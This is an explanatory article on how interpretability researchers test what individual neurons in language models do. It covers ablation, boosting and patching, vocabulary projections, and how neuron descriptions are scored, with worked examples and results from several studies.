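# Causal Tests of Individual Neurons in Language Models and How Their Precision Is Measured

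## What a neuron is and how it reaches the next word

A neuron in a language model is a single number that the model recomputes at every position of a text. Fixed weights determine when the number is large and how it affects the rest of the computation. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, often give a neuron a short description, such as "active on the names of months" or "makes capital cities more likely". If the second description is right, raising the neuron's value should move the names of capitals up the model's list of candidates for the next word, and removing the neuron should move them down. In a causal test, researchers make such a change and record what the model then predicts.

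Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 50 two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They multiplied the value of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2 and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. On most of the questions, changing this one neuron out of hundreds of thousands could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

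### Tokens and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small model in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) has 1.54 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For any text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

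The model first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers. Each of 28 layers in turn then computes a correction and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own residual stream. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its result.

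Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part, which contains the neurons, works only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

### Inside the MLP

The MLP takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream and expands its 1,536 numbers to 8,960, applying a nonlinear function in the process. A matrix called the output projection then reduces the 8,960 numbers to 1,536, and the model adds the result to the stream. A neuron is one of the 8,960 coordinates just before the output projection, and its activation is its value on a given text. The model has 28 layers, for a total of 250,880 neurons.

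The output projection has one column for each neuron, called the neuron's output vector, which is the same for every text. A neuron with activation *a* and output vector *d* adds *a* × *d* to the residual stream. The activation depends on the text and determines how much of *d* is added and with which sign. The MLP's whole correction is the sum of 8,960 such products.

The sign matters in current models. In older designs a neuron had one input vector, and a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, kept its activation from falling below zero. Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out, each neuron has two vectors on its input side, a gate vector *g* and an input vector *v*. With *x* for the rescaled residual stream,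 the common SwiGLU version computes

activation = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*v* · *x*)

where the dot marks a dot product, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, sends large negative ones to nearly zero, and gives slightly negative values for numbers a little below zero. When the gate product is large and positive, the neuron is strongly active, and the sign of *v* · *x* decides whether it adds its output vector or subtracts it. A gated neuron can therefore promote a group of words in one sentence and suppress the same group in another.

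Researchers take the neuron at this point, before the output projection, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates here would change the result. The whole residual stream, by contrast, could be rotated along with every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate of the stream has special standing. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour, on a test of subject-verb agreement. They found that circuits made of neuron activations were smaller by a factor of about 100 than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output.

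### From the stream to a probability

After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream once more. In the common RMSNorm version it divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. It then takes the dot product of the result with one vector per vocabulary token; together these vectors form the unembedding matrix. Each dot product is a logit, the token's score. Write *u* for a token's unembedding vector (with the learned factors folded in) and *s* for the root mean square. The neuron's own share of that token's logit is then

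*a* × (*d* · *u*) / *s*

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same expression without the divisor for the contribution before the final normalisation. The divisor *s* depends on the entire stream, so changing one neuron changes *s* slightly and rescales every logit.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, its output vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the vector for "Paris", and *s* is 3. The neuron adds 4 × 1.5 / 3 = 2 to the logit of "Paris". If the other logits stay the same, the odds of "Paris" grow by a factor of *e*², about 7.4. This raises a starting probability of 1% to about 7%, and one of 50% to about 88%. The same change in a logit can therefore cause a small or large change in probability,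 depending on the starting probability. If the neuron added 2 to every logit, the probabilities would stay the same.

This calculation gives the direct effect, the neuron's influence on the logits through the residual stream alone, with later layers held fixed. In a real run, later layers also read what the neuron wrote, which changes their own outputs. The total effect is the whole change in the model's output, including the part that comes through later layers. For a neuron in layer 3 of 28, the direct and total effects may be very different. Later layers can even remove what earlier ones wrote. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, neurons in early and middle layers tended to reinforce the direction they detect, while those in the last layers tended to write its opposite.

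The words that a neuron's output vector favours are not enough to establish what the neuron does in the model. Ahmad's group had four models judge factual statements true or false. They used only the weights to pick out neurons, and some comparable directions, whose output strongly favours or disfavours words for truth or falsity, and then intervened on each. One or two neurons per model accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Of the rest, some had no measurable effect and others pushed against the correct verdict, though the words they favoured or disfavoured were just as easy to interpret.

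### One neuron, several functions

Many neurons are active on things that have no evident connection. This is called polysemanticity, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widespread in language models. It also occurs in image models. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that was highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, an example cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). The usual explanation is superposition, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a model representing more features than it has dimensions. The model then has to spread those features over shared neurons.

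Estimates of how common polysemantic neurons are in language models depend on how they are counted. A neuron that is active on both river banks and savings banks may have two meanings, or it may just respond to the string "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to words with several senses. For the neurons that the scores flagged, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form rather than involving a different concept. A high score alone is therefore not reliable evidence of polysemanticity, although many real cases remain.

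A neuron's output vector is the same whichever input activates it. Raising the activation in a causal test therefore promotes every group of words that the vector makes more likely, including groups missing from the neuron's description. A description can be correct for one kind of text and still omit part of what the neuron does.

### Needed and enough

Three interventions recur in this work. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a reference value, such as zero or its average, to remove its contribution. Boosting raises the activation by adding to it, multiplying it or fixing it at a high value. Patching replaces the activation with the one the neuron has on another chosen prompt.

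Ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron in a particular context, while boosting tests whether the neuron is enough to change the output. Neither result implies the other. Removing a neuron may have no effect because other neurons contribute the same thing, yet boosting that neuron alone may change the output strongly. The model may also respond to a level of activation that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case boosting shows what the neuron can do but not what it normally does.

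Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how much the two differ, using groups of neurons in three small models. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To reach the answer, Scar, the model must first identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, and the models switched from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Four neurons were enough to put "Simba" ahead in one model, while the other two needed seven and eight.

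Across all his questions and models, Yavuz found 28 cases in which the full group of neurons switched the answer. In 17 of them, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each switched the answer alone, so neither subset was necessary for the switch. He judged whether a subset switched the answer by comparing the logits of the two answers, and did not check the separate subsets on generated text.

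### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Much of the earlier work on individual neurons involved no intervention. Researchers recorded activations on many words, trained a small classifier called a probe to predict a property such as tense from them, and ranked the neurons by how much they helped. The weakness of this method is that a probe can recover information the model doesn't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing wooden letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond uses the word.

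*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) tested this concern experimentally. It distinguished the information that a representation encodes, which a probe can find, from the information that the model uses, which can be detected only by altering the representation and seeing the output change. The main model studied was M-BERT, a multilingual model of an older type that predicts missing words within a text rather than the next word. The "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the model's representation of a word, taken after layers 2, 7 and 12.

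They compared three ways of ranking these coordinates for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. LINEAR used the weights of a linear probe. GAUSSIAN added one coordinate at a time, choosing the one that most improved a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions. PROBELESS required no training and ranked coordinates by how much their average value differed between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words. As checks, they also tested each ranking in reverse and a random ranking.

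In the probing test, GAUSSIAN gave the best ranking for small sets of coordinates, and PROBELESS usually did worse than the other two methods. Antverg and Belinkov then intervened in English, Spanish and French by changing the top-ranked coordinates, and sorted the model's errors. They hoped for errors that kept the same word and changed only the property. When they intervened on tense, for example, "makes" should become "made", and "prepared" would not count.

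In most settings, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 did not change the error rate. Zeroing more produced errors that were mostly common words or stray punctuation. Shifting the coordinates towards the average of the opposite class worked far better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 coordinates in the PROBELESS ranking produced errors on 49% of words, including errors of the intended kind on 37% of words. Zeroing the same 50 produced errors on 1% of words and errors of the intended kind on 0%.

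The order of the rankings largely reversed with the shifting method. For Spanish number in layer 12, PROBELESS reached 40% intended errors with 80 coordinates, LINEAR 23% with 150 and GAUSSIAN 16% with 140. But LINEAR did slightly better on English tense, and PROBELESS also caused more errors of other kinds. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

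The comparison's design somewhat favours PROBELESS. PROBELESS picks the coordinates with the largest difference between class averages, and the intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to that same difference, so its picks move furthest. It is harder to explain in this way why GAUSSIAN did worse than LINEAR, since both rankings come from probes. The percentages date from 2021 and describe coordinates of a whole word representation in a BERT-type model, so they are weak evidence of how often an MLP neuron in a current model would pass or fail the same kind of test.

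## Turning a neuron's description into a testable prediction

Researchers must turn a description such as "active on years" into a list or category of tokens before they can compare it with a model's output. They can do this by reading the texts on which the neuron is most active and inferring what it does, comparing its output vector with the unembedding vector of every token, or raising its activation on sample prompts and recording which logits change. These methods often give different lists for the same neuron, so whether a description passes a causal test can depend on the method used.

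### Predictions from activating texts

The most common method describes a neuron by the text that activates it. A program runs the model over a large body of text and collects the passages where the neuron is most active, and a second language model describes what they have in common. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used this method to have GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

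In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) evaluated 300 of these descriptions, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. Their observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the strings that fit its description and on no others. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. The team also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fit the description.

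On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions, which Huang's team call precision, and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions, which the team call recall. (This precision is a measure of activations, unlike precision at k, which is a measure of outputs.) The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

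The original scores were high because they came from an easier test. Each score was based on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random passages hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake will probably not affect the score. A test that samples equally from everything the description covers will show that half of the description is wrong.

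The interventional test in the same work checks whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in its description. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and patch it into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001.

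Huang and colleagues applied this to groups of neurons whose descriptions mention numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They ranked neurons by the score of the relevant description, patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to the whole layer, and counted how often the output changed as expected. For comparison, they also patched neurons chosen at random and neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test inputs.

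On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing them by descriptions about numbers worked better than random, but far worse than ranking neurons by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant tokens accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang's team found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

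This test is demanding because the patched neurons must carry the whole answer from one prompt to the other. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit of the right year would fail if twenty other neurons still raised the logit of the old one. The result for single neurons also doesn't hold for every model and task, since the layer-23 neuron that Arora's group studied in Llama 3.1 8B could switch the top answer alone. The descriptions' chance-level performance is harder to excuse, because the ranking by activation also used only activations and did pick out neurons that affected the output. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, at least for the test inputs, and much of it was lost when they were turned into written descriptions.

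### Predictions from the output vector

A neuron's output vector gives a prediction without any text at all. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write this vocabulary projection, which they call VocabProj, as

*w* = *W*<sub>U</sub> · LayerNorm(*d*)

where *d* is the output vector, LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding matrix. The result *w* has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest numbers are those the neuron should promote, and those with the lowest are the ones it should suppress.

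The neuron contributes *a* × (*d* · *u*) / *s* to a token's logit. On a given text, the activation *a* and the divisor *s* are the same for every candidate token, so if *a* is positive, the contributions follow the order of *d* · *u*. If *a* is negative, as it can be in a gated MLP, the order reverses and the bottom of the list becomes the prediction.

The projection captures only a neuron's direct effect, because it treats the output vector as if it went straight to the unembedding. That is nearly true in the last layer. But a neuron in an early layer may affect the output mainly by changing what later layers compute, which the projection does not show. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that makes an attention head in layer 5 attend more to the start of the text, which shrinks the head's output.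 Projecting this neuron onto the vocabulary would still produce a ranked list of tokens, but the list would not reveal the neuron's effect on the head. The projection can also miss the effect of a neuron in the final layers if that neuron acts mainly through the final normalisation.

Vocabulary projections are also less reliable in early layers. The unembedding vectors are trained to read the residual stream after the last layer, and a direction may mean something different twenty layers earlier. Gur-Arieh's team found that descriptions based on the projection predicted outputs worst in early layers and gradually improved with depth. Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. This makes vocabulary projections of early neurons easier to interpret, but the words they show may relate more to the current token than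 to the next one.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used the projection to sort neurons by the kind of effect they should have. They studied versions of GPT-2 trained from five random starting points, and first looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in all of them. Only 1% to 5% of neurons met their threshold. In the later layers, nearly all of these "universal" neurons fell into three types.

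Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. For example, one promotes years, meaning whole numbers between 1700 and 2050. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example tokens containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two. One of these promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the rest.

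These types differ in how the projection's values are distributed, so a program can find them without looking at the words. Variance measures how spread out the values are. Skew is the average of the cubed values after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the same standardised values, and is large when a few tokens have values very far from the rest. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The values below are for idealised neurons in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

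| Type | Projection values | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +5 for 10 tokens, 0 for 990 | 0.25 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −5 for 10 tokens, 0 for 990 | 0.25 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real projections are noisier, and their kurtosis is usually much lower than 98. When Gurnee's team examined the skew of neurons in the last four layers, they included every neuron with a kurtosis above 10.

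The types also appear at different depths. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of GPT-2 medium until the final layers, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. The pattern was almost the same in all five versions, and largely held in five Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

These labels come from the weights and are predictions about a neuron's direct effect. They are more reliable in GPT-2 than in current models. GPT-2's nonlinear function never gives an activation far below zero, so a suppression neuron can have little direct effect other than suppression. In a gated model, the activation can take either sign, so the same signature shows which tokens the neuron affects most but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

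A neuron's type affects what a test should measure. If an activation of the idealised prediction neuron adds its projection values to the logits, ten tokens should move up the ranking. The same kind of activation in the partition neuron would change the odds between its two halves by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, without reordering the tokens within either half. Checking the top ten tokens could easily miss this change, particularly if they were all in the promoted half already.

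### Active on one thing, promoting another

An accurate description of a suppression neuron's inputs can lead to the wrong prediction. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons which suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. The projection correctly shows that boosting such a neuron makes years less likely, but someone reading the activating texts would see passages leading up to dates and might reasonably expect the opposite.

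Gurnee's team suspect that such a neuron becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain. The same models contain many neurons that promote years and many that suppress them. On this view, each neuron provides an imperfect estimate, and their combined estimate is better than any single one. The weights and activations are consistent with this account, but the team did not test it by removing some of the neurons.

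The text that activates a component can also differ in subject from the words it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a component that is mainly active on sentences about business and finance but promotes words related to war. Either half of this description is misleading alone, but together they suggest that the component contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A test on prompts about business competition would therefore be more likely to show its normal role than a test on prompts about battles.

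To see how often this happens, the same team compared two descriptions of each of 100 features, one based on texts that activate the feature and one based on the projection. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear relation. All the descriptions had passed tests of both inputs and outputs, so poor descriptions are unlikely to explain all the differences.

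### Predictions from measured token changes

Researchers can also measure a component's effect directly instead of calculating it from weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this with a method they call TokenChange. They run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then run it again with the component's activation fixed at a high value. For each token in the vocabulary, they average the change in its logit over all positions. They then give GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most, and it writes a description.

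Because the whole model runs, the result estimates the neuron's total effect, and the method can work even for an early neuron whose projection is meaningless. The result also depends on the passages and on the chosen activation. If a neuron promotes one group of tokens in legal text and another in recipes, through different later layers, the result would average the two effects and obscure the difference between them.

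Using a neuron's measured effect as a prediction risks circularity. If boosting a neuron on certain prompts raised the logits of "cat" and "dog", boosting it by the same amount on the same prompts will raise them again. The prediction becomes informative when the test uses new prompts, a different boost strength, or ablation instead of boosting.

Both output-based methods take far less computation than collecting activating texts. For all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh's team estimated that collecting those texts takes about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, even with a small sample of text. The projection takes less than a hundredth of that, and TokenChange takes even less.

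### Which source predicts better

Gur-Arieh's team scored descriptions from all three sources in two ways. For the input-based evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro used each description to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The team took the component's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average of these values was higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

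For the output-based evaluation, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", while the researchers held the component's activation at a fixed value. They used two positive and two negative values, chosen to shift the next-token probabilities by set amounts, which gave 12 texts. They produced sets in the same way for two other components picked at random. GPT-4o mini then chose which of the three sets best fit the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

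The components included 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the input-based evaluation, descriptions from activating texts passed for 86% of these neurons, those from token changes for 74% and those from the projection for 71%. A more elaborate method, which writes several descriptions from activating texts and keeps the best, reached 90%. In the output-based evaluation, descriptions from outputs did better than those from activating texts, including those from the more elaborate method. But output scores reached only 45% to 50% for these neurons and for the MLP features of Gemma 2, compared with about 66% for directions in the residual stream.

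The table shows, for three further settings, the percentage of sparse autoencoder features for which each kind of description passed. The 95% margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points.

| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input / output | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input / output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
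| Projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token changes | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three combined | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

Activating texts clearly describe inputs best. The other two sources describe outputs only slightly better than activating texts here, or no better, though their advantage was larger for Gemma 2. In the GPT-2 MLP, none of the sources did much better than guessing. Combining the sources improved the input scores in all three settings but barely improved the output scores.

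The input scores for neurons and features are not comparable, because useless descriptions pass at different rates. These features have an activation of exactly zero on most text, and a description fails if its feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, so a useless description of a feature will score close to 0%. Neurons rarely have an activation of exactly zero, and a useless description of a neuron should pass about half the time. The 71% for projections of neurons is therefore less impressive than it looks.

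The output-based evaluation is also more lenient than a test of named tokens. A vague description can pass if the two random components produce text on other subjects. The judge receives texts from positive and negative activations together, and the team did not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, so a description that gets the direction wrong could also pass. They call the evaluation fairly noisy. However, unlike Huang's test, it does not require patching to replace one correct answer with another, and it can detect a component that only makes some words more common.

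### Several groups of words in one neuron

A single description of a neuron is adequate only if the neuron's weight vector has a single theme. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, allow for several themes. Their method, ROTATE, splits the vector into directions called vocabulary channels, each of which should favour one group of related tokens. It uses only the weights, without running the model on text.

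ROTATE relies on kurtosis, the statistic that picks out prediction neurons. As a check, the paper compares neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers in two models. The typical single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in one model and 95% in the other. A neuron with low kurtosis might then be a mixture of several directions that each have high kurtosis.

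To find a channel, ROTATE starts from the neuron's weight vector *w* and rotates it into a new vector *v*, adjusting the rotation to minimise

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s projection) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*)

The first part rewards a projection in which a few tokens stand out. The rest penalises turning too far from the original vector. Without this penalty, the method could drift to a high-kurtosis direction that the neuron doesn't contain. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times for each vector. It also hides "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the training data and whose unusually long or short vectors would otherwise draw the search towards them.

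Avrahamy's team applied this to 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They tested a channel of the gate vector by having a language model write some sentences that should activate the neuron and others that should not. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% for directions taken from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

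They then removed channels from the gate vector *w*. Removing a channel *v* of length 1 replaces *w* with *w* − (*w* · *v*)*v*. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating examples to the channel with which it had the largest dot product. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Some of this contrast is expected, because removing the channel with the largest dot product should usually reduce the activation most. But the arithmetic does not guarantee that the activation will fall nearly to zero.

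To test the output vector, Avrahamy and colleagues used a prompt in which each item repeats after an arrow, such as "cat → cat", and put the neuron's vector where the next item would go. The model then tends to generate words that the vector represents. Removing a channel cut the share of generated tokens that were among that channel's top 50 by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised the share by 14% to 24% on average, though with standard deviations of 55 to 60 points. The result shows that the groups of words are separable within the vector, but not how much the neuron changes the probabilities of those words in ordinary text, where its contribution is one of thousands.

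An input may match only one channel of a neuron's gate vector, but an active neuron writes all its output channels at once. If one output channel is for months and another is for military ranks, a test that expects only months would count every rank as an error, even though ranks were predictable from the weights.

ROTATE also improved descriptions of when neurons are active. For 150 neurons in Llama, a language model compared summaries of the channels with the elaborate descriptions from activating texts. On examples ranked 100 to 500 by activation, it chose the channel summaries 63% to 69% of the time. On the top 100 examples from the same corpus, it chose them about as often as descriptions that combined activating texts and the projection. This suggests that descriptions based on the strongest examples miss some of what neurons do at the ordinary levels of activation that ablation removes.

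### Writing the prediction down

Even an accurate description is usually too vague to score. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions. Another description mentioned sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark counts. To remove this ambiguity, they treated each description as a finite set of strings, so that "years between 2000 and 2003" becomes "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". Whoever writes the set must decide whether "between" includes both ends, and should do so before seeing the results.

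For outputs, the equivalent is the predicted token set. Before the test, researchers name the tokens the neuron should promote or suppress. They can take these from the top of a projection, for example the first 50 tokens, or list them based on a description. They can also name a category, such as capital cities, and accept any member, including those nobody thought of beforehand. A category needs a rule for doubtful cases, because a judge who has seen the output may otherwise count Sydney as a capital city.

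The prediction must also include a direction. In a gated model, this means specifying both the sign of the activation and the expected effect on the tokens. Raising a negative activation towards zero weakens the neuron's usual effect, so "boosting" such a neuron may suppress the tokens it normally promotes.

Ablating a neuron where it is inactive changes almost nothing, so a fair ablation test uses prompts where the neuron is normally active and the predicted tokens are plausible continuations. A boosting test can also use neutral prompts if the claim is only about what the neuron can do. Both tests should use different prompts from those used to write the description.

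The way spelling variants are counted can change a score a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues note that a common word often has four tokens, capitalized or not and with or without a leading space. If boosting a neuron puts all four versions of "Paris" in the top ten, the score is one hit or four, depending on whether the variants are merged. Merging avoids counting one word four times, but it can hide real differences, since Gurnee's team found near-duplicate neurons that responded differently to variants of the same word.

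Words that are split into several tokens are also harder to test, because an intervention on the next token can promote only the first piece. If the vocabulary splits "Budapest" into "Bud" and "apest", a rise in "Bud" could just as well lead to "Buddha" or "Budweiser". The prediction can leave out names that need more than one token, or accept a first piece only when few other words begin with it. The test can also let the model continue and score the finished word, but the score then depends on the later tokens the model generates as well.

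A full prediction for a capital-city neuron might then be that fixing its activation at +6 on 200 new prompts about travel will raise the average logit of 40 listed capitals relative to the rest of the vocabulary. It would also include that setting the activation to zero will lower the same average on those prompts where the activation is normally above +2. Each capital has at least one single-token form, and its logit is averaged over all such forms.

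## Ablation: removing a neuron's contribution

Setting a neuron's activation to zero, as in the capital-city prediction, is one way to remove its contribution. In general, an ablation replaces the activation *a* with some value *v*, which changes the residual stream by (*v* − *a*) × *d*, where *d* is the neuron's output vector. The amount removed depends on *v* as well as on the neuron, and some choices of *v* strengthen the contribution instead of removing it.

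### Four replacement values

Write *a*(*x*) for the neuron's activation on a prompt *x*. Researchers usually choose *v* in one of four ways:

- Zero ablation: *v* = 0.
- Mean ablation: *v* = [*a*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a*(*x*<sub>N</sub>)] / *N*, the average over a reference set of *N* texts.
- Resampling: *v* = *a*(*x*<sub>r</sub>), where *x*<sub>r</sub> is a text drawn at random from a pool.
- Patching: *v* = *a*(*x*′), where *x*′ is a partner prompt that differs from *x* in a chosen respect.

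Usage varies, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for the fourth method.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on "The capital of France is" and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris". The neuron's average activation over 100 questions about capitals is 4. Its activation is 1 and 5 on two random passages, and −2 on the partner prompt "The currency of France is". The table shows the direct effect of each replacement on "Paris", assuming that the probability of "Paris" starts at 50% and the other logits stay the same.

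| Method | *v* | Change in activation | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Mean | 4 | +1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Resampling, first passage | 1 | −2 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Resampling, second passage | 5 | +2 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Patching | −2 | −5 | −2.5 | 8% |

Zero ablation removes exactly what the neuron contributed. Patching goes further because it causes the neuron to make "Paris" less likely. Mean ablation and the second passage make "Paris" more likely, so a researcher who used only one of them might conclude that the neuron suppresses "Paris" even though it promotes it.

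The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. If the neuron's average over general text were 0.2, mean ablation would lower the logit by 1.4. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that mean ablation and resampling delete information that varies across the reference set and preserve what is constant. If a neuron had an activation of 4 on every question about capitals, mean ablation over those questions would change nothing, even if the model's answers depended heavily on the neuron.

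This can help when the claim is narrow. Researchers testing whether a neuron distinguishes France from Japan may want to leave its general contribution to questions about capitals in place. To test the broader claim that the neuron promotes capitals, they should include text on other subjects in the reference set.

### Position in the text and inactive neurons

A neuron has a separate activation at every position, so researchers must also decide where to ablate it. Suppose a neuron in an early layer is active on "France" but not on "is", the last word of the prompt. Ablating it only at the last position, where the model predicts the next word, would do almost nothing. Ablating it at every position would change what later attention layers bring from "France" to the end of the prompt. For a neuron in the last layer, both options have the same effect on the next word, because no attention layer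 follows. If the model generates more text, the program has to repeat the ablation at each new token.

The average for mean ablation should come from comparable positions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for example, averaged activations over the last tokens of grammatical sentences. An average over all positions could be very different for a neuron that is mainly active at the ends of sentences.

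Zero ablation does nothing to a neuron whose activation is already zero, but the other methods can give it a nonzero activation. If a neuron that responds to months has zero activation on a prompt about cooking and its average activation is 0.5, mean ablation adds half of its output vector to the residual stream. Patching from a prompt about dates could add much more. Both interventions would then boost the neuron, even though the researcher calls them ablations.

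Positions where the neuron is inactive also dilute its average effect. If zeroing a neuron lowers the logit of the right word by 1 on the 2% of tokens where it is active, the average drop over all tokens is only 0.02. The simplest precaution is to report the activation before and after the intervention and to give a separate score for positions where the neuron was active.

### Values outside the normal range

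Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron, but other neurons may rarely or never output it. If a neuron stays near 6 on most text and rises to 9 before a month, setting it to zero changes it by 6, twice as much as the month does. The model's predictions may then get worse because later layers receive an input unlike anything in training, even if the information about months was unimportant.

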